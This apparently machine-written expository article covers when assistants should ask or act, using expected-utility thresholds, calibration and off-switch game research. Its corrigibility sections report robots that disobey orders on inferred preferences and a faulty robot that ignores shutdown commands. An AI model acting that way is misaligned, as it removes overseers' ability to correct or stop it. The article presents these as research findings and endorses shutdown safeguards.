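# When ask-or-act rules fail: wrong confidence estimates and wrong estimates of the user's costs

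## The rule for asking or acting and the numbers it needs

A software agent uses an ask-or-act rule to choose between acting on its own and asking its user first. Suppose a user tells an assistant with access to their calendar and email to set up the budget review with Dana for Thursday, and the address book lists two Danas. The assistant can immediately send the invitation to the Dana who works in finance, or it can ask which Dana the user means. Sending it immediately spares the user an interruption if the guess is right. If the guess is wrong, the invitation goes to someone who shouldn't have it, the right Dana doesn't hear about the meeting, and someone has to fix the mistake, possibly on the day of the meeting.

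The assistant can go wrong in two ways. It makes a silent error when it takes a wrong action without asking, although asking had the lower expected loss. It asks a needless question when acting had the lower expected loss. Both definitions depend on what the assistant could expect when it made the choice, so a question is not needless just because the answer confirms the assistant's guess.

In decision theory, the rule is to compare the expected losses of asking and acting, then choose the option with the smaller expected loss. The arithmetic is simple, but the numbers it needs are hard to estimate.

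### Horvitz's expected-utility rule

Eric Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, gave the comparison its classic form for software that assists people. Horvitz worked at Microsoft Research, and "mixed-initiative" is the name for interfaces in which either the person or the software may take the next step. His agent looks at some evidence, such as the words of an email, and infers a probability p that the user has a certain goal, such as scheduling a meeting. It can then act or leave the user alone. Four outcomes are possible, and each gets a utility between zero and one (A stands for acting, G for the user having the goal, ¬ for "not"):

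- u(A,G): the agent acts and the user wanted it to.
- u(A,¬G): the agent acts and the user did not want it to.
- u(¬A,G): the agent does nothing although the user had the goal.
- u(¬A,¬G): the agent does nothing and the user wanted nothing.

Weighting each outcome by its probability gives two expected utilities:

expected utility of acting = p × u(A,G) + (1 − p) × u(A,¬G)

expected utility of not acting = p × u(¬A,G) + (1 − p) × u(¬A,¬G)

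These are two straight lines when plotted against p, and they usually cross once. Acting is better to the right of the crossing point and worse to the left. Setting the lines equal and solving for p puts the crossing point at harm / (harm + benefit), where the harm of unwanted action is u(¬A,¬G) − u(A,¬G) and the benefit of wanted action is u(A,G) − u(¬A,G). With made-up utilities of 1 for wanted action, 0 for unwanted action, 0.3 for a missed chance to help and 0.8 for rightly staying quiet, the harm is 0.8 and the benefit is 0.7, so the agent should act once p exceeds about 0.53.

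The crossing point depends on the situation, as Horvitz stressed. An unwanted window disrupts a user more when they are deep in another task, so u(A,¬G) falls and the agent needs a higher probability before it acts. The crossing point is lower on a large screen, because the window gets in the way less, and when the user is in a hurry, because a missed chance to help is then worse for them.

Asking adds a third line, which requires two more utilities: one for dialogue with a user who has the goal and one for dialogue with a user who does not. Asking someone who wants the service is usually a little worse than just providing it, and asking someone who does not want it is usually much better than imposing it, so the dialogue line is flatter than the line for acting. If these utilities are 0.9 and 0.6 in the example above, two thresholds replace the single crossing point. The agent does nothing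 below a probability of 0.25, asks between 0.25 and about 0.86, and acts above that.

The agent should never ask, however, if this user dislikes pop-up questions enough to lower the dialogue utilities to 0.6 and 0.3. At every value of p, at least one of the other two lines is then higher than the dialogue line. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that offer help unprompted, extends this reasoning to any number of options. If each option's expected utility is a straight line in p, the best choice at any p is the option with the highest line, and an option whose line is never highest can be ignored. The survey treats Horvitz's analysis as one instance of this rule.

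### LookOut

Horvitz tried the rule in LookOut, an add-on to Microsoft's Outlook email program. Each time the user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that the user would want to see the calendar or make an appointment. If the probability was above the higher threshold, LookOut searched the text for a date and time, opened the calendar and filled in a draft appointment, which the user could edit and save. If it was between the thresholds, LookOut asked whether the user wanted this. If it was below the lower threshold, LookOut did nothing unless the user clicked its icon.

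The probability came from a support vector machine, a classifier that learns a boundary between two groups of examples. Its initial training set held about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. In an ordinary inbox, far fewer than half the messages probably concern scheduling, and a classifier trained on an even split tends to overstate the probability there unless someone corrects for the difference. LookOut kept learning by storing a message as a relevant example when the user opened the calendar soon after reading it. Horvitz gives no figures for how often its probabilities matched what users wanted.

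LookOut had default utilities. Users could change them, and LookOut would recompute its two thresholds, or they could set the thresholds directly. Horvitz points out that a threshold set directly still implies some set of utilities, even if the user hasn't thought about them.

LookOut used a separate model to time its offers. Horvitz and his colleagues recorded how long several users spent on a message before they called up the scheduling service by hand. The delay increased with message length along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then faster, before levelling off. LookOut used a default version of this curve to hold back its offers until the user had probably finished reading. It could also fit a curve to one person's habits, or wait a fixed time if the user preferred.

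If the user ignored its question, LookOut waited, made an apologetic gesture (in one mode it appeared as an animated character) and disappeared. It waited longer when the probability that the user wanted the service was higher, and longer still if it detected a "hmmm". However, the expected-utility equations had no separate term for the possibility that the user wouldn't answer.

LookOut's mistakes did little harm because a wrong guess still left the user looking at roughly the right part of the calendar, with a draft that nobody else had seen. An assistant that sends invitations can do more harm because its mistakes reach other people.

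### The same rule in minutes

In the example of the two Danas, the user has already asked for something, so doing nothing no longer makes sense and the lower threshold no longer applies. The agent only has to choose between acting and asking, so a simpler form of the rule is enough. Let p now be the agent's confidence, the probability it assigns to its intended action being right for the user. Let L be the error cost, what the user loses when the agent acts wrongly. Let c be the question cost, the time, effort and interruption a question imposes on the user, excluding any wait for the answer. Assume for now that the answer always leads to the right action.

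Acting has an expected loss of (1 − p)L. Asking costs c whatever p is. The agent should therefore act when (1 − p)L is less than c, which is the same as

p > 1 − c/L.

This is Horvitz's threshold between dialogue and action, with utilities of 0 for acting rightly, −L for acting wrongly and −c for asking.

Suppose that if the agent invites the wrong Dana, the user loses 20 minutes noticing the mistake, withdrawing the invitation, apologising and finding another slot. Reading and answering a question takes 1 minute. The confidence threshold for acting is then 1 − 1/20, or 0.95. At a confidence of 0.90, acting has an expected loss of 2 minutes, so the agent should ask. At 0.98, the expected loss is 0.4 minutes, less than the minute a question takes, so the agent should send the invitation.

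Only the ratio of c to L matters, so both can be measured in minutes, money or annoyance, as long as they share a unit. If L were 5 minutes, the threshold would be 0.80. If L were 200 minutes, the threshold would be 0.995, and the agent would have to tell a one-in-a-hundred risk from a one-in-two-hundred risk, which is a lot to expect of a confidence estimate.

L depends on what happens after the mistake. If the user sees the invitation straight away and swaps the Danas in 2 minutes, L is 2 and the threshold falls to 0.5. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) includes this in its rule, REVOIR, by counting the correction a user may offer afterwards as part of the value of acting. In a question-answering task where users could correct answers with little effort, asking first often had no advantage under REVOIR.

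An agent should leave some actions out of the calculation. Tang and colleagues treat authorisation separately from costs, so the agent may not take an action the user has not permitted, however large the expected benefit, though it may still ask for permission.

### An older relative: Chow's reject rule

The threshold 1 − c/L is older than assistants of this kind. C. K. Chow studied machines that recognise printed characters (*An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions*, 1957) and later described the best rule for a recogniser that may decline to classify an input (*On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, 1970). Hellman and Raviv state this rule for two classes (*Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, 1970). The recogniser rejects an input when the probability of the more likely class falls below a threshold set by the relative costs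 of error and rejection.

The ask-or-act rule matches Chow's rule exactly. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2020) writes Chow's rule with an error cost of 1 and a rejection cost of c, so the machine classifies only when its top probability exceeds 1 − c. Dividing the meeting costs by 20 gives an error cost of 1 and a question cost of 0.05, so the threshold is again 0.95. But a rejected character goes to some unspecified other process at a fixed cost, while a question brings back an answer that the agent then uses.

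Two results from this literature apply here. The first is that an error in the agent's confidence changes its decision only if it moves the estimate across the threshold. When c is 0.2, the threshold is 0.8, and as Charoenphakdee and colleagues observe, the decision is the same whether the true probability is above 0.88 or above 0.96. In the meeting example, an agent that reports 0.99 when the true probability is 0.96 still acts correctly, but one that reports 0.96 when the true probability is 0.93 acts when it should ask.

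*Multiple Reject Thresholds*, a study of pattern classifiers, shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities contain errors. It proposes using a separate threshold for each class instead. Likewise, the rule is optimal for an agent deciding whether to ask or act only if the agent's confidence estimates are correct.

### What a question is worth

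The simple form of the rule assumes that an answer removes all doubt, but real answers can be partial, vague or irrelevant to the task. Value of information covers these cases. It is the expected improvement in the final decision from hearing an answer, before subtracting the cost of the question. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) compute it for language-model agents. They take the expected utility of the best action after each possible answer, average these utilities by how likely the answers are, and subtract the expected utility of the best action available now. The agent asks when the result exceeds the cost of the question.

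At a confidence of 0.90, acting in the meeting example has an expected loss of 2 minutes. If the answer settles the matter, the expected loss falls to zero, so the question is worth 2 minutes, more than the 1 minute lost by asking. If users sometimes give answers that leave doubt, such as "the usual one", and the average confidence after an answer is only 0.97, an expected loss of 0.6 minutes remains. The question is then worth 1.4 minutes, so asking is still better. When the answer settles the matter, the question is worth exactly (1 − p)L, and the general rule reduces to the simple one.

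A question can reduce uncertainty without helping the assistant decide what to do. Suppose both Danas are free only at three o'clock on Thursday. Asking whether the user prefers mornings would teach the assistant something about the user, but the assistant would book three o'clock whatever the answer. Tang and colleagues state formally that an answer has no positive information value if it changes neither the agent's beliefs, nor its permissions, nor the value of its later actions. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues reject the common practice of choosing the question that reduces uncertainty most, because a question can reduce uncertainty a lot even when its answer is irrelevant to the task. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) uses this idea in Ask2Decide, a test of agents. Each task is an optimisation problem with some facts missing, and a solver computes how much each missing fact can change the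 best decision, so no human judge has to rate the questions.

Some evidence suggests that the fuller calculation helps. Dong and colleagues combined two guessing games, one with 1 point for identifying an animal and one with 10 points for diagnosing a disease. With a question cost of 0.01, their method reached a utility of 14.14, compared with 11.49 for the best hand-tuned confidence threshold. A likely reason is that the threshold 1 − c/L is higher for a decision worth 10 points than for one worth 1, while a hand-tuned threshold is the same for both. In a household planning task, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues report that REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of user preferences, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions, and asked about a fifth as many questions. A language model played the user in those trials. Simulated users always reply and don't get irritated, so the result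 supports the logic of the rule more than it supports any particular question cost.

Papers define "information value" differently. Tang and colleagues use it for the value left after subtracting the question cost, while Nguyen-Hien and colleagues use it for the whole expected value of acting after the answer. Figures from different papers can't be compared without checking which definition each one uses.

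### Asking for a fact or handing over the decision

An agent in doubt can also give the whole task back, in effect telling the user to send this invitation themselves. Machine-learning researchers study this choice as learning to defer. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) train two functions together, a classifier that makes predictions and a "rejector" that decides whether the classifier or a human expert should handle each case. If only wrong predictions are penalized, the best rejector defers whenever the classifier's probability of being right is no higher than the expert's. This rule therefore requires the human's error rate, which the simple ask-or-act rule does not use.

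When an agent defers to an expert, its own knowledge goes unused. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a small constructed case in which two yes-or-no features together determine which of four labels is correct. The machine sees only the first feature and the expert only the second, so each can narrow the labels to two and guess correctly half the time. No policy for choosing between them can do better, because whoever decides is still missing a feature. If the expert passes the second feature to the machine, the machine is right every time.

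The case of the two Danas has the same structure. The assistant knows the calendars, and the user knows which Dana they mean. If sending the invitation by hand takes the user 4 minutes, handing the task over takes four times as long as answering a question, and the result is no better. Handing over makes sense when the answer would not help enough, for example when the invitation needs a tactful note that the assistant cannot write even with all the facts.

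### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration and discrimination are two separate measures of how good an assistant's confidence estimates are. An assistant is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so 80 out of 100 bookings it gives 80% confidence turn out right. Its estimates discriminate well if they rank successes above failures, even if the percentages themselves are too high or too low.

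Two imaginary assistants show how much calibration and discrimination can differ. Each makes 100 bookings and would get 80 of them right without asking. Assistant one reports 0.80 every time. It is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination, because it gives right and wrong bookings the same number. With a threshold of 0.95, it asks all 100 times, which takes 100 minutes. Acting every time would lose 400 minutes to 20 mistakes at 20 minutes each, so asking every time is the best policy available with the information this assistant has.

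Assistant two reports 0.60 for each of the 80 good bookings and 0.50 for each of the 20 bad ones, so its discrimination is perfect but its calibration is poor. Under the 0.95 threshold it also asks 100 times, and 80 of those questions are needless. Its record shows that a threshold of 0.55 would separate the good bookings from the bad ones. The assistant would then ask 20 questions, take 20 minutes and make no mistakes. Reading its numbers differently is therefore enough to fix assistant two, whereas assistant one needs better information about each booking.

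### The inputs and how each can be wrong

The rule needs a confidence estimate, the cost of an error and the cost of a question. Its simple form also assumes that the user will reply and that the reply will help.

- Confidence: the agent may report 0.97 for bookings of which only 80 in 100 turn out right, and tests of language-model agents have found errors in this direction.
- Error cost: a designer may count the minutes it takes to send a new invitation and overlook the meeting that failed to happen, or may treat as final a mistake that the user could undo in seconds.
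- Question cost: a question that takes 1 minute to answer at a quiet moment may take far more from someone whose train of thought it breaks.
- Availability, meaning whether the user will answer and how soon: the user may be on a flight, and by the time the reply arrives both Danas may have filled their Thursday.
- The effect of the answer: the user may misread the question, reply to a different one or not know, and the agent then pays for a question and still has to guess.

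## What a wrong confidence or a wrong cost loses

A wrong estimate does harm only when it changes the agent's choice between acting and asking. The user's loss then depends on the true probability that the action is right and on the true costs.

### The excess loss of one decision

So far p has stood for the agent's confidence. From here on, q is the confidence the agent reports, and p is the true probability that the intended action is right, meaning how often actions like it turn out right. L and c are the true error cost and question cost, and L′ and c′ are the agent's estimates of them. The agent acts when q > 1 − c′/L′, but the user's expected loss depends on the true values. It is (1 − p)L if the agent acts and c if it asks.

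The excess loss is the expected loss of the agent's choice minus that of the best choice available. If the agent picks the better option, the excess loss is zero, however bad its estimates were. If it picks the worse one, the excess loss is the gap between the two:

excess loss = |(1 − p)L − c|

The agent's estimates affect whether it chooses wrongly, but this formula for how much a wrong choice loses uses only the true values. It can also be written as L × |p − t|, where t = 1 − c/L is the correct threshold, so a wrong choice loses more the further the true probability p is from t.

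The table shows four cases for the two Danas, with an error cost of 20 minutes, a question cost of 1 minute and a correct threshold of 0.95. Only one of each agent's inputs is wrong.

| Wrong input | True p | Threshold used | Choice | Expected loss if it acts | Loss if it asks | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence of 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.95 | acts | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Confidence of 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.95 | asks | 0.4 | 1 | 0.6 |
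| Question cost of 4 | 0.85 | 0.80 | acts | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Question cost of 0.25 | 0.97 | 0.9875 | asks | 0.6 | 1 | 0.4 |

The 3 minutes in the first row are an average loss per booking. Over 100 such bookings, acting saves a minute on each of the 80 that turn out right and loses a net 19 minutes on each of the 20 that don't, for a total loss of 300 minutes. On any single booking, the user will probably notice nothing wrong.

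An agent that assumes the error cost is 5 minutes instead of 20 also uses a threshold of 0.80, so it makes the same choices as the agent in the third row.

The formula also limits the excess loss. A wrong confidence changes the choice only if the threshold lies between q and p, so p can't be further from the threshold than it is from q. The excess loss is therefore at most L × |q − p|, or 3.4 minutes in the first row. By the same argument, a wrong question cost alone loses at most |c′ − c| per decision, so an estimate that is within half a minute of the true cost loses at most half a minute each time.

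Two errors can also cancel out. If the overconfident agent in the first row overestimated the error cost at 100 minutes, its threshold would be 0.99 and it would correctly ask. Correcting only the error cost, to 20 minutes, would make the agent act when it should ask.

### One silent error against many needless questions

An agent that acts when it should ask has an excess loss of (1 − p)L − c. This is at most L − c, or 19 minutes in the example, when the action is certain to be wrong. An agent that asks when it should act has an excess loss of c − (1 − p)L, which is at most c, or 1 minute. Raising L from 20 to 200 minutes raises the first limit to 199 minutes and leaves the second at 1 minute.

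An agent that asks whenever it has any doubt can lose more time than one that never asks, because needless questions add up. Suppose an assistant handles 1,000 bookings. Its intended action is right with probability 0.98 in 990 of them and 0.5 in the other 10. Compared with making the better choice for each booking, always asking loses 0.6 minutes on each of the 990 easy ones, or 594 minutes in all. Never asking loses 9 minutes on each of the 10 hard ones, or 90 minutes in all.

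The order reverses if the hard bookings are also the important ones. If an error on any of those 10 loses the user 200 minutes, never asking has an excess loss of 990 minutes. Which habit is worse therefore depends on how many tasks fall on each side of the threshold and what is at stake in them, and neither can be determined from a single case.

### When small errors in the costs are cheap

Suppose the true probability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 across an agent's tasks, and the agent knows it exactly for each task. Its only mistake is to take the question cost as c′ instead of c. This moves its threshold by |c′ − c|/L, which changes its decision only on tasks whose probability falls between the correct threshold and the one it uses. Because the probabilities are spread evenly, these tasks make up a share |c′ − c|/L of the total.

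Within the gap, the excess loss is zero at the correct threshold and rises in a straight line to |c′ − c| at the other end, so it averages half of that. Multiplying the share by the average gives the excess loss per task:

|c′ − c|/L × |c′ − c|/2 = (c′ − c)²/(2L)

The extra loss grows with the square of the error, so small errors add very little. An agent that takes the question cost as 2 minutes when it is really 1 loses an extra 0.025 minutes per task, or 1.5 seconds. With every number right, the rule's average expected loss here is 0.975 minutes per task, so this error adds less than 3%. An error three times as large, with the question cost taken as 4 minutes, adds nine times as much, 0.225 minutes.

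Overestimating a cost and underestimating it by the same factor lose different amounts. When the true question cost is 1, taking it as 0.25 loses 0.014 minutes per task, while taking it as 4 loses sixteen times as much. For the error cost, the underestimate is worse: dividing it by four loses sixteen times as much as multiplying it by four. In both cases, the larger loss comes from the estimate that makes the agent act too readily. This holds for an even spread, but an assistant whose tasks are nearly all easy has many more chances to ask needlessly, as the 1,000 bookings showed.

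Small errors in an estimate can cause large losses when confidence scores cluster at one value, as those of language models often do. Take the imaginary assistant that reports 0.80 for every booking and is right 80% of the time. If it estimates the question cost at 3.9 minutes, its threshold is 0.805, so it asks every time and has no excess loss. If it estimates 4.1 minutes, the threshold is 0.795, so it acts every time. That 12-second difference in one estimate adds 300 minutes of excess loss per 100 bookings. If the scores were spread evenly, the 4.1-minute estimate would cause an excess loss of only 24 minutes per 100 tasks.

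### The off-switch game

A single confidence figure leaves out how good or bad the outcome might be. Research on whether a machine would let people switch it off represents this with a probability distribution over what the action is worth to the human.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) describes a game in which a robot can act on its own, propose the action and wait for the human's decision, or switch itself off. The action is worth U to the human, where U is negative if the action does harm, and switching off is worth 0. The robot's goal is to benefit the human, but only she knows U. If the robot waits and she is rational, she allows the action when U is positive and switches the robot off when U is negative.

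If the action looks good on average, the robot's gain from waiting is the probability that U is negative times the average harm in those cases. This is the term (1 − p)L in the ask-or-act rule, the expected harm that a question would prevent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, with a rational human, the gain is never negative and is positive whenever the robot gives some probability to both harm and benefit. The gain is zero when the robot is certain of either one.

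*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) includes an example from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who helped design the game. Rob, an AI assistant, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. If the hotel's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, booking it outright is worth 10 on average and asking first is worth 18. If the range is −10 to 90, Rob can be 90% sure that she wants the hotel. Booking is then worth 40 and asking 40.5, so Rob should still ask. But the gain is only 0.5, so asking would be worse than booking if the question took even one unit of value from Alice.

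The proof assumes that questions are free. In *CIRL Corrigibility Is Fragile*, Freedman and Gleave (2022) drop this assumption and find that the best possible agent will sometimes act on an uncertain plan without asking. They don't see this as a defect, because a household robot that asked permission before picking up each mug would be useless.

Once questions have a cost, the width of the robot's belief matters a great deal. Suppose the action is worth 1 on average and the robot's belief about U follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. With a standard deviation of 2, the action has a 31% chance of doing harm, and the gain from deferring is about 0.40. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the chance of harm is about 2% and the gain is about 0.004. If a question costs 0.1, the robot should ask in the first case and act in the second. (The switch comes at a standard deviation of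 about 1.07.)

A robot that holds the narrow belief when the wide one is correct will therefore act without asking, with an excess loss of about 0.30 each time. Its estimate of the action's average value is exactly right, so a test that only compared its average predictions with average results would not reveal that the robot should have asked.

Making the robot more doubtful than the evidence warrants can make it less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled a designer who builds a robot for customers with varying tastes. The robot gets a noisy signal of what each customer wants, and it was most useful when the spread of its belief was exactly what the evidence justified. A wider spread gave it a stronger incentive to wait but made it less useful, because a robot that discounts the signal can't tell which action is worth proposing. Usefulness fell faster with a wider spread when the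 robot had more actions to choose from.

### Misjudging the person who answers

A robot has less reason to ask someone who may give the wrong answer. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone shouldn't give the child an off switch. The value of asking therefore also depends on an estimate of how reliable the human is.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) works out the robot's best choice for any belief about U and any pattern of human error. Wängberg and colleagues note that the game describes any agent that can hand a decision to a human, with or without an off switch. The choice depends on five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average benefit if good, its average harm if bad, and the probabilities that the human decides correctly when it is good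 and when it is bad. Asking avoids the harm of bad actions that the human blocks but loses the benefit of good actions that she blocks.

In the normal distribution example, suppose the human is equally likely to err in either direction. With the wide belief, even a question with no cost is worth asking only if she errs less than about 22% of the time. With the narrow belief, the limit is about 0.4%. An overconfident robot therefore has two reasons not to ask. It estimates that asking would prevent little harm, and that even ordinary rates of human error make her answer too unreliable to use.

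The robot can also misestimate the human's reliability while its belief about the action is correct. If she errs 10% of the time, the gain from asking under the wide belief is about 0.22, more than the question cost of 0.1. If the robot overestimates her error rate as 25%, it calculates a negative gain, acts without asking, and has an excess loss of about 0.12.

Even a correct answer can reach the agent garbled. Neth imagines a noisy channel that may turn Alice's "yes" into a "no". In the hotel case where Rob is 90% sure, a garbling rate of little more than 1% makes booking without asking the better choice. Neth also questions whether a real agent would always value free information. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may avoid it for fear of being misled, and an agent that isn't certain it will update its beliefs correctly may also have reason to avoid it.

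A simple yes or no can leave the agent unsure what the human meant. Freedman and Gleave describe a game of 100 rounds in which a robot proposes an action worth −1 and the human tells it to shut down. The best robot concludes that the first action was bad, but it stays on anyway and in the next round proposes another action that might be worth more. Adding a third reply, "wait", fixes this, because the human can then reject one proposal without ending the game. With the two Danas, the assistant needs to know whether "no" means the other Dana or no meeting at all.

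Sometimes the agent is right to act because it knows something the human doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an assistant has code for deleting files. The code works on either the old or the new version of the user's operating system, but not both. Only the user knows which version is running, and only the assistant knows which version the code works on. Running code that matches the system is worth 3 on the old version and 5 on the new one. Running code meant for the new version on the old one crashes the system (−5), while running code meant for the old version on the new one fails without a crash (−1).

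Part of the value of asking comes from what the user learns from the question. If the assistant always asks without saying which code it has, the user does best to approve on the new system and refuse on the old one, for an average of 1. The assistant does better by running old code at once and asking only about new code, for an average of 1.75. If the assistant said which code it had when it asked, the user could approve exactly the matching pairs, and the average would be 2.

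*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) gives an example of how much can be lost when a question is uninformative. A warehouse robot's sensors show that a shelf bracket has partly collapsed, so the fast grab it plans will probably bring down the stack, with an expected loss of 840. On a sound shelf, the grab would be worth 430. The floor operator can't see the bracket and puts the chance of a hazard at 30%, so she would estimate the grab's average value at 49 and approve it. Asking her would cost 100 and wouldn't change the decision, so the robot goes ahead.

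The robot's calculation is correct given how the operator would respond. A question from the robot could still have prevented the harm if she had understood it as a warning. Asking would then be worthwhile as long as the robot's estimate of the chance that she wants a hazardous grab stopped was at least 12%, and in Tong's example it is 50%.

### A wrong model of what the user wants

An agent can also leave the truth out of the possibilities it considers. Statisticians call a model with this fault misspecified. The fault is harder to correct than a wrong probability, because the agent misinterprets the evidence that ought to correct it.

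*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives an order each round, infers from the orders what the human wants, and decides whether to follow the latest one. The human sometimes gives poor orders. With a correct model, a robot that acts on the preferences it has inferred produces more value for her than one that always obeys, but it can only do so by sometimes disobeying.

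They then tested two errors in the model. The first was a wrong estimate of how reliable the human's orders are. This made no difference to a robot that picks the preferences that make the orders most likely, because the error scales all the inferred preferences by the same factor and leaves the best action unchanged. It did affect the robot that is optimal under a correct model, which combines the orders with prior beliefs and now gave the orders the wrong weight. An ask-or-act rule couldn't rely on the first robot's protection from this error, because scaling the preferences up makes the stakes look larger while a question still takes one minute of the user's time.

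The second fault was in the robot's list of what the human cares about. In simulations with ten relevant features, a robot whose model lacked some of them disobeyed too often and could do worse than a blindly obedient one. A robot whose model had extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than it needed to but still did better than a blindly obedient one. An assistant's model lacks a relevant feature if it describes meetings only by time and length when the user also cares who else attends. The assistant will then mistake some of the user's deliberate choices for errors and be confident that it should override them.

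Milli and colleagues also tested a way for the robot to detect missing features. The robot obeys the first ten orders and records how often it would have chosen the ordered action anyway, using only the preferences it inferred from that order. With a sound model, the two should match nearly every time. If they match too rarely, the robot treats its model as missing something and keeps obeying. This check raised the robot's earnings when features were missing and did not lower them in the long run when none were missing. Milli and colleagues recommend that designers err on the side of obedience for now.

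Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, constructed a case in which the robot's uncertainty gives it no reason to listen. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the framework behind the off-switch game, a machine learns a person's goals by interacting with them. Carey's robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, depending on a preference that only the human knows. In 10% of cases, a programmer has made a sign error that causes the robot to value the risky action at 2 or 54.

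So in 5% of cases, the robot is faulty and the risky action is disastrous. The robot takes the action whatever the human orders, which contributes −2.5 to the average result. She gains at most 2 in the other cases, so the average is negative whatever she does. Letting her order a shutdown doesn't help, because the faulty robot ignores the order.

The faulty robot is still uncertain about the human's preference, and its probabilities for the two possibilities are correct. But under its faulty values the risky action is better in both cases, so no answer could change its choice. It therefore calculates that asking is worth nothing, and it would act without asking if a question had any cost at all. The off-switch game theorem doesn't cover this robot, because the proof requires correct beliefs about what the human wants.

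Carey's alternative is to hard-wire the robot to obey a shutdown command. This restores a positive average of 0.9, as long as the robot can't avoid the situations in which the command works. Carey therefore argues for a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately and that still works when the rest of the system contains serious mistakes.

Carey also found a gap in the check for missing features. A robot that can't tell a good action from a bad one, and records both under one name, will predict the human's orders perfectly during the trial period, pass the check, and then perform the bad action every time. An assistant whose address book had merged the two Danas into one entry would do the same. It would correctly predict each week that the user would invite "Dana", and then send every invitation to the wrong Dana.

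In a preface to the post with Freedman, Gleave replies that any method can fail if someone implements it wrongly, though some are more fragile than others. He adds that, to his knowledge, the designers of CIRL never claimed to handle errors of Carey's kind. He accepts that the problem is real. An assistant convinced that a user loves vanilla ice cream may not change its mind when the user says "please no give me chocolate", because it can attribute the request to a bias against admitting to plain tastes. Gleave still prefers an assistant that asks only when it is unsure to one that asks about everything, provided its uncertainty is calibrated. *The Veto Variable* (2026) also names calibration as a condition, and adds that the human's interventions must be a good enough guide to what she wants.

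Carey and Gleave agree on the mathematics but differ over how much protection an agent needs against its own faults. The answer depends on how much a wrong action loses. When it loses 20 minutes, occasional silent errors from a flawed model are tolerable, and hard-wired deference on every booking would probably lose more than it saved. When a wrong action can't be undone, L − c is very large, and a safeguard that depends on the agent's own confidence is weakest when that confidence is wrong. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* ranks deference strictly above the task, so that no degree of confidence about the task can outweigh it.

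## Getting a confidence number from a language model

The examples so far gave the assistant a confidence of 0.90 or 0.97, but a language model doesn't come with such a number. A developer has to decide which event the number should describe, then choose how to get it from the model.

### Which event the number describes

In the example of the two Danas, at least three different probabilities could be taken as the assistant's confidence. The probability that the request is fully specified is low, because "Dana" fits two people. The probability that the next step is right may be 0.99 if that step is only to open the user's calendar. The probability that the whole task succeeds, meaning the assistant invites the right Dana to the right meeting, may be 0.6, so the assistant can be nearly certain of each step and still invite the wrong person.

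*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) argues that the number stated at each step should predict whether the whole task will succeed. Long tasks usually have several valid routes, so it is often unclear whether a single step was correct, but the outcome is a clear success or failure. Of the three numbers, this one is closest to the p in the ask-or-act rule, because the user's loss depends on how the task ends. However, the number doesn't show where the doubt comes from.

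Oh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents*, split an agent's total uncertainty into parts that add up:

uncertainty of the task = uncertainty of the request + the sum over all steps of (uncertainty of the action + uncertainty of what comes back)

"What comes back" covers replies from the user and results from tools. According to the paper, most existing methods measure only how unsure a model is of its answer and take the question as given. Asking the user mainly reduces uncertainty about the request and does little about an unreliable website or a search the model isn't good at.

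### Two searches with the same confidence

Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, uses the request "find me a shirt" to show why the source of uncertainty matters. Suppose a shopping assistant reports a confidence of 0.6 for that request, which gives no size or colour. It also reports 0.6 for a request for a men's white linen shirt, size medium, with a button-down collar, under $40. That request is complete, but the shop has dozens of near matches with patchy descriptions.

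Suppose a wrong shirt takes the user 20 minutes to send back and a question takes 1 minute. Buying straight away has an expected loss of 8 minutes in both cases. The simple rule has a threshold of 0.95, so the assistant would ask both times.

For "find me a shirt", the reply "blue, medium" might raise the confidence to 0.95 and cut the expected loss to 1 minute. The question is then worth 7 minutes and takes 1. For the linen shirt, the user has nothing to add, so the confidence stays at 0.6 and the question is worth nothing. The assistant should read the listings more carefully instead. If that raises its confidence to 0.9, it saves 6 minutes without interrupting anyone. (It could also show the user a listing and ask for approval, but then the user has to do the checking. If that takes 10 minutes, it loses more than the 8 it could save.)

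### Token probabilities

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens it wrote gives the probability of the whole text. This product shrinks as the text gets longer. For example, twenty tokens with a probability of 0.97 each have a product of 0.54. A common fix is to take the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which in this example stays at 0.97 however long the text is. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) uses this mean as one of its confidence scores. Neither the product nor the mean needs another call to the model.

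Both figures measure how predictable the wording was, given everything before it. That can differ a lot from the probability that the action is right for the user. If a model has already chosen one Dana in its reasoning, her address will probably be almost fully predictable, even if the choice was a guess.

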